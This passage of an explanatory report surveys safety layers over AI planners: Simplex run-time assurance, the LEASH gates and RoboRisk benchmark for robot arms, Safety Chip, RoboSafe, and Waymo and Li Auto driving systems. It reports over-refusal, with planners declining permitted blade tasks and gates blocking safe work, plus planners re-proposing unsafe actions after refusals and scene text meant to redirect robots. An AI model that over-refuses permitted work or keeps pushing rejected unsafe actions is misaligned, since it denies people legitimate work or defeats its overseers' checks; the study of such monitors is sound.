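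The interface caused part of the trouble. The model's actions were invalid 34% of the time when it had to write out both an action and its target, but only 2% of the time when it chose from a numbered list. With the list, however, it tended to pick arbitrarily when unsure. The headline figures also understate the importance of planning. Letting a model revise its plan once, after seeing how the website behaved, substantially raised its success rate, so some apparent failures of execution were failures of a plan that didn't fit the site.

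Other experiments disagree about which layer matters more. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollab*, tested all four combinations of a small and a large language model on 289 questions that required searching the Chinese web:

| | Small executor | Large executor |
|---|---|---|
| Small planner | 18.3% | 27.3% |
| Large planner | 24.6% | 34.6% |

Enlarging the executor helped slightly more than enlarging the planner, but the 2.7-point difference is about eight questions and could be chance. The large planner multiplied the success rate by 1.34 and the large executor by 1.49. If the two effects were independent, enlarging both would give a success rate of 36.7%, close to the actual 34.6%. Keeping one layer small did not cancel out the gains from enlarging the other.

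*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of three models as planner and executor on 158 hard web tasks, counting a task as achieved if at least one of five attempts worked. With GPT 4.1-mini writing step-by-step plans, changing the executor raised the share of tasks achieved from 5.1% to 10.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor, changing the planner raised it from 5.7% to 10.7%. The worst planner for Gemini was Gemini itself, so using the same model at both layers isn't always best.

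In two other studies, the planner mattered more. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, enlarged one component of a web agent at a time and found that the same proportional increase in size helped about a third more in the planner than in the executor. Training only the planner gave an average success rate of about 48% on four websites, against 40% for training only the executor. The planner-only setup, with a trained planner over an untrained language-model executor, resembles the combination missing from the network study, but its planner was also a language model.

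*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap on 84 tasks in banking, travel booking and office work. The system scored about 30% when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the planner, even with a stronger model as executor. It scored about 50% when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the executor and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was the planner.

The executor has more to decide in some of these systems than in others, which explains much of this disagreement. In the office tasks, the executor calls a ready-made tool, such as one that schedules a payment, so the main difficulty is deciding which tools to use and in what order. A web agent told to filter results by price still has to find the right control on an unfamiliar page, and the executor on the large network has to pick the right machine from a crowded subnet. A stronger planner helps little when its instructions leave the hardest decision to a weak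 executor. In that case, engineers can improve the executor or have the planner name the host to isolate instead of only the subnet.

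## LEASH and the Simplex architecture: safety layers that can stop the planner

In the simulated network defence, neither layer could veto the other, and Google's ER 2 orchestrator has to veto its own instructions. Control engineers have long had another option, letting a capable controller run the machine until a separate safety layer overrides it. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. LEASH, published in November 2026, adds a similar layer to language models that control robot arms, but that layer relies on another learned model to judge what is safe.

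### The Simplex architecture

Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software without shutting anything down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a better process because the last change to its control code had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, and if the new version has a bug, upgrading the majority brings the system down.

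Simplex instead keeps a simple, trusted controller ready beside the complex one. The complex controller proposes each command, and a monitor calculates what state the command would leave the machine in. If the trusted controller could still recover from that state, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over. The team demonstrated this with a computer balancing an inverted pendulum. They invited audiences to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and the bugs could not make the control worse.

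Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify. A short check can confirm that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

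A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether the command is right. Simplex checks only whether the machine could recover from it. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight software is supposed to stay within the limits of a second controller. The second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

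### A braking example

Simplex is one form of run time assurance, a class of mechanisms that override an unverified controller while the machine is running. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain why such a mechanism can't wait until the machine breaks a rule. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine in states from which it can still avoid a crash.

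Take a warehouse robot that drives towards a wall at its top speed of 2 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is

*v*² / 2*a* = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot, moving at 2 metres a second, can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the trusted controller must start braking at 1.2 metres. At 1 metre a second, it could wait until 0.35 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes basing this kind of margin on how much the machine's state can change in one time step as a common technique.

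Once the robot is safe, the monitor can return control to the complex controller, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). Some systems do this immediately, while others wait for a release condition, which helps prevent repeated switching between the two controllers.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the physical model behind it. On a wet floor that halved the braking force, the robot would need 2 metres to stop. If it began braking at 1.2 metres, it would hit the wall at about 1.3 metres a second. Assuming weaker brakes would prevent the collision but make the robot slow down needlessly on dry floors. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that the switching rule depends on how well engineers know the region from which the trusted controller can recover.

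*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safety controller execute correctly in every control cycle, so the guarantee is lost if an operating system fault crashes either one. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs both on a separate processor, where faults in the complex controller can't affect them.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots since 2014, and Lockheed Martin's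 *Auto GCAS* gives the number as 13. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. Fighter pilots sometimes fly low on purpose, and a system that repeatedly took control from them would itself be dangerous.

### What a distance check misses

Hazards such as walls and the ground are easy to express as positions and speeds, but many household hazards are not. *LEASH* gives the example of an arm that follows a collision-free path and puts a phone in a bowl of water. A monitor that measures only distances and forces would allow the movement. Engineers could add a rule about phones and bowls, but the monitor would then have to recognise a phone and determine whether the bowl contained water. It would also need rules for hair dryers, candles and pills.

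A suitable fallback is hard to define too, since stopping doesn't help an arm that is pouring from a kettle.

*Bridging Intelligence and Instinct* (Zhang and Lu, 2023), an early proposal for robots run by language models, puts an "instinct" layer beneath the language model to check every command and refuse unsafe ones. Each of the layer's modules would run on its own chip. The layer mainly deals with older hazards, such as hitting obstacles and overloading motors, while LEASH is aimed at hazards such as phones in water.

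### LEASH's three gates

LEASH is part of the harness, the software that connects a language model to a robot's cameras and motors. Under LEASH, the planner has no standing permission to move the robot. It needs a "lease" for each task, action and critical operation, and each lease comes from a separate gate:

| Gate | When it checks | What it permits | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Before planning starts on an instruction | Planning for that instruction | The task ends |
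| Action | Before each movement or longer skill | That movement or skill | The planner proposes another |
| Commit | During a skill, before the gripper opens or pours | That release or pour | The planner chooses a safer action or stops |

In one simulated task, the robot has to put a cup of water on a coaster, with a laptop in between. The request is harmless, so the task gate lets it through. The action gate rejects a route over the laptop, and the planner proposes a detour. When the cup is above the coaster, the harness pauses the arm and the commit gate checks that the robot can safely let go. This check is needed because someone could have put a hand on the coaster after the action gate approved the detour.

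Each gate sends the camera images, the instruction and the last five actions to a decision model (Jev by default), which returns a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) for a fixed question instead of writing text. The task and action gates allow anything above 0.5. The commit gate's threshold is only 0.3, even though it covers operations that may be irreversible. The scores are for different questions, so they may not be directly comparable.

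When a gate refuses an action, the planner receives the refusal but not the reason. Its instructions are to look at the scene again and find a substantially different plan, not to resubmit the same action, and not to abandon the task because of a single refusal.

Only the task gate can end a task, because the decision models reason less well than the planner. If the action gate wrongly rejects a safe movement, the planner can try another, whereas wrongly approving a dangerous one can cause harm. The drawback is that the planner can also keep proposing unsafe movements after a rejection. If a gate missed 5% of unsafe proposals, and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe proposal in ten getting through would be about 40%.

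The biggest difference from Simplex is that LEASH has no trusted controller to take over, so after most refusals the planner that made the unsafe proposal chooses again.

### The RoboRisk results

The same researchers built RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real robot arm. Some of its instructions are harmful in themselves, and the robot should refuse them. Others are reasonable but need a safer plan than the obvious one. In the remaining tasks, something unexpected happens partway through, the scene contains text meant to redirect the robot, or the robot has to remember an earlier warning.

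The harm rate includes near misses. In some categories, a robot that reaches for the dangerous object counts as having caused harm even if it then stops. Safe success means finishing a safe job, or correctly stopping or refusing an unsafe one.

Without LEASH, harm rates for the six models ranged from 9.06% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 76.92% for Grok 4.7 on the real arm. The table gives each result without LEASH and then with it:

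| Planner | Harm, 276 simulated runs | Safe success, simulated | Harm, 13 physical runs | Safe success, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% → 0% | 78.99% → 80.80% | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% → 1.45% | 72.10% → 78.62% | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% → 12.68% | 23.19% → 51.09% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% → 5.80% | 75.00% → 79.71% | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
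| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

Harm fell for every planner. The physical results are weaker evidence than they look, because zero harmful runs out of 13 is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. Astra's zero harmful runs out of 276 in simulation is much stronger evidence, although those runs cover only 92 tasks, each run three times.

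LEASH added little time or cost. For Astra and Sol, the average simulated run went from 245 to 249 seconds, and the gates cost about half a cent out of a total of 79 cents. A Jev call takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, so ten calls in a run take at least 15 seconds. The average rose by only 4 seconds, probably because the task gate ended some harmful tasks early.

### Refusals and unfinished tasks

Safe success includes correct refusals, so it can rise without the robot getting more work done. Excluding tasks that the robot should refuse from the start, Astra's safe successes fell with LEASH from 141 to 136 of 189 simulated runs, while Sol's rose from 125 to 130. Both did worse with LEASH on the tasks that tested memory, where Astra's safe successes fell from 30 to 22 of 45.

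LEASH's effect was clearer on the tasks that needed a safer plan, where it mostly turned harmful runs into unfinished ones. Without LEASH, Astra caused harm in 20 of 63 runs, succeeded in 36 and left 7 unfinished. With LEASH, it caused harm in none, succeeded in 38 and left 25 unfinished.

False refusals by Jev probably caused some of those unfinished runs. When the researchers used GPT-6 Luna for the gates instead, Astra succeeded in 55 of the 63 runs, still without harm. But Luna took about 12 seconds for each review, which the researchers considered too slow. Luna was also the worst planner in the simulation, so a model that is bad at controlling a robot can still be good at judging another planner's plan.

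Planners can also refuse too much without a gate. Two of the physical tasks involved moving a blade near a mannequin's hand. Even without LEASH, every planner except Grok declined to move the robot arm, and none completed either task with LEASH. When a phone or a power strip replaced the mannequin's arm, the same models started at once. In simulation, Astra and Sol rarely declined similar tasks. The absence of harm on the real robot arm is therefore partly due to planners refusing to work near people.

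An extreme case was the Dream API, a commercial robot-control service that the researchers tested without LEASH on 13 adapted tasks. It caused no harm, but its safe success rate was only 28.2%, and a low harm rate is not very informative if the robot does very little.

### Unsafe actions that passed

With Astra or Sol as planner, more than 99.9% of the actions that Jev approved at the action and commit gates were safe. This figure depends heavily on the planner, because a gate that approved everything would score nearly as well if the planner almost never proposed anything unsafe. The figure also doesn't measure false refusals, because the robot never carried out the rejected actions, so the researchers could not label them.

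More unsafe actions passed the action gate when the planner was weaker. The count was 25 to 33 with Luna and 13 with Gemini. Some of the harm that remained with Luna came from clumsy movement, such as knocking things over, which a check on the plan may not catch.

Gemini caused harm in 16 of its 276 simulated runs under LEASH, and nine of those 16 involved an unexpected event. Without LEASH, it caused harm in eight runs with an unexpected event, so the gates did not measurably reduce harm in these tasks. The design can miss a hazard that appears after the action gate has approved a movement. For example, the arm may already be carrying a knife towards a basket when a hand appears in it. The commit gate checks again only before the gripper opens or pours, and by then the knife may be above the hand.

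Delay makes this gap hard to close. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* points out that even a correct intervention can come too late, and that no filter can undo physical harm. If the warehouse robot's monitor needed 2 seconds for each check, the robot would have to start braking 5 metres from the wall instead of 1.2. LEASH can wait for Jev because the arm holds still during a review. Monitoring a moving arm continuously would require much faster checks.

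### A policy shared by planner and gates

Besides its gates, LEASH includes a written safety policy of 13 rules. The planner and all three gates receive these rules, but the planners in the runs without LEASH did not. The comparison therefore tests the gates and the policy together, and the totals don't show how much the gates added.

The policy given to the planner probably prevented much of the harm. Jev's task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and Astra and Sol refused the rest. With OpenAI's Decisions API as the decision model, the task gate blocked 4 of the 87 instructions that were harmful from the start. Astra still caused no harm on any of them, so either Astra or a later gate must have stopped the other 83. No test gave the planner the policy without any gates, which would show how much the policy achieves alone. The researchers decided against testing each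 component separately because it would have taken thousands more runs.

Because the planner and the gates share a policy, the planner can avoid proposing actions that the gates would reject. However, an omission in the policy affects every layer. The rules cover electrical devices in liquids, unsuitable materials in heating appliances, hazards to infants, medication limits and allergies, all of which appear in RoboRisk. A household hazard that the rules don't cover would be a harder test, because the planner and the gates might both miss it.

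The gates also use the same cameras as the planner, so a blurry image could mislead both. Jev judged 81% of instructions correctly in simulation but only 67% to 73% on the real arm, probably because the real images were worse.

### Safety Chip: rules in formal logic

A gate can also check actions against exact rules. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, had people write constraints in English, such as not picking up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge. A language model translated them into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always happen, eventually happen or happen before something else. An expert then checked the translation, which is easier than writing the formula from scratch.

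A program monitors the robot's actions and blocks any that would break a rule. The planner then gets an explanation of which rule the action would have broken and tries again. LEASH does not provide this explanation.

The researchers tested Safety Chip with GPT-4 on simulated household tasks, with one to five constraints at a time. With the constraints only in its prompt, the planner obeyed all of them in 54% to 62% of runs. With Safety Chip and expert-checked formulas, it did so in every run and still completed 98% of the tasks. Without the expert's check, the safety rate was 84% on navigation tasks and 94% on object-handling tasks. The program still enforced its formulas, but some of them didn't match what the person had meant.

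The prompt-only approach did much worse with more rules. On a real Spot robot with more than five constraints, it never obeyed them all, while Safety Chip always did. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Astra's results with LEASH's written policy suggest that newer planners follow such rules far better.

Safety Chip's guarantee holds only if someone has thought of the rule and the program has the true state of every relevant object. In the tests, the simulator supplied those states. In a real kitchen, a learned vision system would have to detect whether a bowl contains water, and the proof would be no more reliable than that detection.

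### RoboSafe: rules written for the scene

*RoboSafe* (2025) tries to cover more hazards by having a language model write the rules as the robot works. Before the robot switches on a microwave, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash analyzes the scene, retrieves similar cases, and writes a short test, such as checking whether there is a metal fork inside. A Python program runs the test and blocks the action if the answer is yes. Gemini also derives rules about order and timing from the instruction, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing step.

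The study compared this with two other kinds of gate on simulated household tasks. The figures are averages over three robot planners, all based on GPT-4o:

| Safeguard | How it judges an action | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No check | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules written by people | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | A language model's verdict | 7.6% | 24.1% |
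| RoboSafe | A rule that a language model writes for the scene | 4.8% | 89.0% |

AgentSpec rarely interfered with safe tasks, but its rules missed most of the hazards. ThinkSafe caught nearly all the hazards but also stopped about three-quarters of the safe tasks. RoboSafe had the best balance on these tasks. But its starting examples came from the same benchmark as the test, so it might do worse in a kitchen with unfamiliar hazards.

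RoboSafe did much worse on long tasks where the danger came from the order or timing of the steps. It raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 36.7%, so nearly two-thirds were still unsafe. The study reports that RoboSafe added only 0.02 seconds to each action, but that probably leaves out the time Gemini needs to write the rule. LEASH's decision models, chosen for their speed, take at least 1.5 seconds.

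Running the rule as code makes the result easier to inspect than Jev's score, because a person can read the rule and see why the robot stopped. But the rule can still be wrong. If Gemini overlooks the fork, the program will test for something else.

Newer gates also combine language models with formal methods. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists SafeGate, which checks robot tasks against safety contracts with a logic solver, and LogicGuard, which uses temporal logic to criticise a planner's actions.

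A robot could combine several of these checks, with a fast Simplex monitor for collisions, formal rules for known hazards such as medication limits, and a learned gate for everything else. But false refusals would add up, because each check can block an action by itself. If three checks each independently rejected 5% of safe actions, together they would block about 14%.

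## Driverless cars: a language model as the slow part of a driving system

A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 21 to 28 metres in the time LEASH needs for one safety check. Several companies that put language models in cars therefore use a faster network to drive and the language model to provide guidance on unusual scenes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses this design. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto introduced a similar one in 2024, then replaced it a year later with a single model that does both jobs.

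### Waymo's fast and slow encoders

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network with three parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It outputs a list of objects along with embeddings, which are learned vectors that describe the scene. A vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also takes images, runs alongside the encoder. Waymo trained the VLM using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned it on its own driving data. A world decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory.

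The fast encoder handles sudden events, such as an object appearing from behind a parked car, while the VLM helps with scenes too rare for the rest of the system to have learned much about. Waymo's example of a rare scene is a burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it. The car has no geometric reason to stop, but the VLM can send a signal that prompts it to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls these signals "hints" and adds that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own.

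The full-size models are too large to run in a car. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, and the student models run on board.

A separate onboard layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that Simplex relies on a checker and a backup simple enough to trust, while Waymo describes its checker as AI-based. The checker also may not be fully independent, because the world decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the decoder missed a pedestrian, the error could affect both.

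### When the parts disagree

Waymo does not disclose which part prevails if the fast encoder detects an open lane but the VLM's output favors turning back. There may be no fixed rule, because the decoder is a trained network and the weight it has learned to give each input could vary from scene to scene. A Waymo conference slide labels the VLM's input to the decoder as embeddings, which are no easier for people to read than the vector inside Helix 02. Waymo has not said how often the VLM updates its output or how often the decoder follows it.

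In the case of the burning vehicle, a trajectory past the fire might hit nothing and break no traffic law, so the onboard check could approve it. The VLM would then be the only component likely to recognise the danger, but Waymo does not say that the VLM can veto a trajectory.

Waymo also doesn't say what the car does after the check rejects a trajectory. A car that brakes hard in fast traffic may be hit from behind, so it needs either a safe trajectory in reserve or a new one very quickly.

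### How advice enters a fast planner

*DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from Tsinghua University and Li Auto, shows in more detail how a slow model can advise a fast one. Its vision-language model described the road and weather, picked out the few objects likely to matter and then planned in stages. It first chose manoeuvres from 17 categories, such as slowing down or changing lanes, then described what each one was responding to and how long it should last, and finally wrote out a trajectory as a series of points.

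The combined system, DriveVLM-Dual, passed this trajectory to a conventional planner. An optimisation-based planner would start its search from the VLM's trajectory and could move away from it. A neural-network planner would take the trajectory as an input alongside newer sensor data and produce its own trajectory. Because VLMs judge distances poorly, a conventional detector also gave the VLM the positions and past motion of objects. The VLM had to rely on the image for objects that the detector missed, such as debris.

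The two halves ran on separate chips without waiting for each other. The fast planner could "selectively receive" the VLM's trajectory, so it had the final choice. The VLM took 410 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 5.7 metres.

Tian and colleagues tested the system on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded city scenes lasting about 20 seconds each. UniAD and VAD are two existing driving networks that served as the fast planner:

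| System | Average distance from the human driver's path | Planned paths with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 0.40 m | 0.27% |
| UniAD alone | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| UniAD with the VLM | 0.39 m | 0.20% |
| VAD alone | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| VAD with the VLM | 0.31 m | 0.10% |

The VLM's own plans had nearly twice as many collisions as VAD's, yet VAD did better with the VLM's advice than without it. In Anthropic's tests with a robot arm, by contrast, language models made a competent VLA worse. One likely reason for the difference is that VAD, which was better at driving than the VLM, made the final decision and could discard bad advice.

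These results are weaker evidence than they look. The car never drove the planned paths, so other traffic could not react to them. A very simple network came within 0.44 metres of the human path, far closer than UniAD, which suggests that doing well on the test doesn't require much understanding of the scene. The test also consists largely of ordinary driving. For the difficult scenes that motivated the design, Tian and colleagues reported how well the VLM described the scene and chose manoeuvres, but not how well the combined system drove.

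### Li Auto's system of 2024

Li Auto presented its production version in July 2024. According to KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self-driving tech*, engineers cut the response time of Li Auto's VLM from 4.1 seconds to 0.3 seconds. At 40 kilometres an hour, this reduces the distance a car travels before the advice arrives from about 46 metres to about 3 metres. When the VLM detected a pothole, it might suggest slowing from 40 to 32 kilometres an hour. Li Auto estimated that the fast network could handle 95% of everyday driving without this kind of reasoning.

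Lang Xianpeng, who led the work, gave the rates in an interview published by KrASIA, *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*. The fast network had just over 300 million parameters and ran at more than 10 hertz, while the VLM had 2.2 billion and ran at 3 to 4 hertz. Both ran all the time, and the fast network frequently queried the VLM for advice, much as the sequencer in ATLANTIS called its deliberator. The fast network produced the trajectory. Hand-written rules blocked extreme commands, such as turning the steering wheel 180 degrees, and the driver could take over.

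Li Auto began the full release on 23 October 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out 'end-to-end + VLM' smart driving system via OTA* (2024). NVIDIA's *VLA* (2025), a summary of a talk by Li Auto, puts the total at more than 400,000 cars by the following March. This is evidence that the design was practical to sell, but not that the VLM made the cars safer. Li Auto does not seem to have published crash or takeover rates that compare cars with and without the VLM.

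### Why Li Auto merged the two models

By then Li Auto had announced a replacement. In 42HOW's *Can VLA Revolutionize Autonomous Driving by 2025?* (2025), Jia Peng, Li Auto's head of intelligent driving development, said the two separate models were hard to train together. The other problems Jia listed were a weak understanding of 3D space, too little driving knowledge, limited memory bandwidth and difficulty handling the many ways people drive through the same situation.

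Li Auto also changed its approach because the system learned mainly by copying human drivers and struggled in complex, unfamiliar situations. Management concluded that adding a VLM had not solved this problem, according to KrASIA's *Li Auto’s E2E architect departs as company shifts focus to VLA*. The new approach added reinforcement learning in simulation, so that the model could train on situations missing from the recordings (42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*, 2025).

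The replacement is a VLA that combines the fast and slow parts and determines when to reason slowly. It first shipped in the Li i8 in August 2025 and reached the rest of the company's AD Max line in September, according to ChinaEVHome's *From End-to-End to VLA* (2025). The change gave language-based reasoning much more authority, because the VLA plans the trajectory itself, while the old VLM could only advise the network that did.

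Merging the parts also means that a larger model has to run fast enough to control the car, whereas in a two-part system only the smaller network does. Zhou Guang, head of the Chinese supplier DeepRoute.ai, told the same conference as Jia that his company's VLA processed about 5 frames a second on current hardware and would reach 20 on the next generation. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 2.8 metres between frames at the lower rate and 0.7 metres at the higher one.

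It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the merged model drives better. In December 2025, Lang responded to criticism of VLAs from Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree. Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder’s Criticism of VLA Model* (2025) reports Lang's view that two months of results had proved the VLA to be the best solution for autonomous driving. But he also argued that real-world data matters more than a model's architecture. If so, merging the two models may explain little of any improvement. Li Auto also changed its training method and onboard hardware at about the same time, which makes the effect of merging the models even harder to isolate.

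### Where the two designs stand in 2026

Li Auto has stayed with a single model. In March 2026 it presented a next-generation version with a new encoder for 3D space (Li Auto, 2026). The encoder addresses one of the weaknesses Jia had listed. In August, Waymo defended the use of separate parts.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, gives its slow model even less authority than Waymo appears to. The model sends structured guidance about the scene to the planner and never outputs a trajectory. According to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a fast layer that runs dozens of times a second controls steering and braking under formal safety rules. Mobileye says it aims to keep generative models out of the safety loop.

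Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, whereas Li Auto sells assisted driving, so its merged model has so far always had a human driver who can take over.

### One network or several

Tesla and the British company Wayve both argue for a single end-to-end network that takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts this with the older practice of splitting driving into components and engineering them largely by hand. Wayve says a single network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions.

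Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes that separate modules were much easier to debug, but says that putting human values into code was very difficult. If a delivery van blocks a narrow street, how long the car should wait and how far it may cross the centre line depend on who is coming the other way and what they seem to expect. Li Auto's engineers often found that changing a rule to fix one case broke another. Hand-designed interfaces between modules can also lose information. If the perception module reports only "pedestrian, 8 metres ahead", the planner can't account for the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

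Much of this argument doesn't apply to Waymo, because Waymo trains its parts together. When the decoder gets a trajectory wrong in training, the correction adjusts both encoders. The encoders also pass on learned embeddings as well as named objects. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training a network, not the number of parts it has.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how well engineers can check what the system perceives. Waymo's fast encoder has to list the objects around the car, so engineers can compare the list with what was there. They can discover that it missed a cyclist even if the car avoided the cyclist by chance. If a network output only steering commands, they would see no error in the same drive. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calls a single-network design easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy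 at scale.

A company also has to justify each new release before it drives without a human driver. Waymo does this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results. The developer of a single network could also write one, based on simulation and road tests of the whole system. But a separate check makes part of the argument easier to reuse for later releases. If the check reliably enforces a minimum following distance, that limit holds whichever version of the network proposed the trajectory. The VLM's embeddings remain hard to inspect even with the check.

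Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo publicly supports this claim with its own experience rather than a published comparison. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour the company because of its long head start.

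Few developers seem to rely on a single network. Li Auto's 2024 system kept its hand-written limits, and Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram, though Wayve has published little about what the sub-system does.

### What the crash record can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

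| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that American law requires, and they include crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes that cause any injury, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in the last row would be about 74%.

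The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so it doesn't measure how Waymo compares with a careful driver. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

Independent researchers also found a large reduction in crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash and use different benchmarks, but the size of the benefit clearly depends on how it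 is measured.

Neither study can show how much the VLM or the onboard check contributed, because the cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, keep to speed limits and have no driver who could be drunk. They can also request more information from a remote human agent in unusual situations, which are often the ones the VLM is meant to help with. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, the earliest of which predate Gemini.

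Measuring the VLM's effect on the road would require two fleets, identical except that one had no VLM. At Waymo's current injury rate, if the VLM prevented half of injury crashes, each fleet would need to drive about 35 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it prevented one in ten, each fleet would need about 2 billion miles, more than seven times Waymo's total so far. It would cost far less to simulate the same scenes, such as a burning vehicle or a police officer directing traffic by hand, with the VLM switched on and off. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles a week, but it does not seem to have published such a test.

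## Planners and interpreters that use a language model as translator or proposer

In the driverless cars, a trained network determines how closely the car follows a language model's advice, using a rule nobody can read. In other systems, a conventional program with rules people can inspect, such as a planner or an interpreter, makes the final decision. The language model either translates a request into a form the program accepts or proposes a plan for the program to check.

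### From a sentence to a plan

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Most read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description has two files (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). The domain file defines which facts can hold and which actions are available. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are true afterwards. The problem file lists the actual objects, the facts at the start and the goal.

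Suppose someone tells a robot arm: "The green block is sitting on the red one, and the blue one is next to them. Build a tower with red on top, blue in the middle and green at the bottom." An engineer has already written a domain file with four actions: pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, lift it off another block, and stack it on another block. The language model writes only the problem file, whose main lines are:

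```
(:objects red blue green)
(:init (on green red) (on-table red) (on-table blue)
       (clear green) (clear blue) (hand-empty))
(:goal (and (on red blue) (on blue green)))
```

A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. To stack one block on another, the hand must be holding the first and the second must be clear. The arm can't pick up red at the start, because green is on it. The shortest plan has six steps:

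| Step | Action | Why the action is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift green off red | Green is clear and the hand is empty |
| 2 | Put green on the table | The hand is holding green |
| 3 | Pick up blue | Blue is clear and on the table |
| 4 | Stack blue on green | Green is clear |
| 5 | Pick up red | Red has been clear since step 1 |
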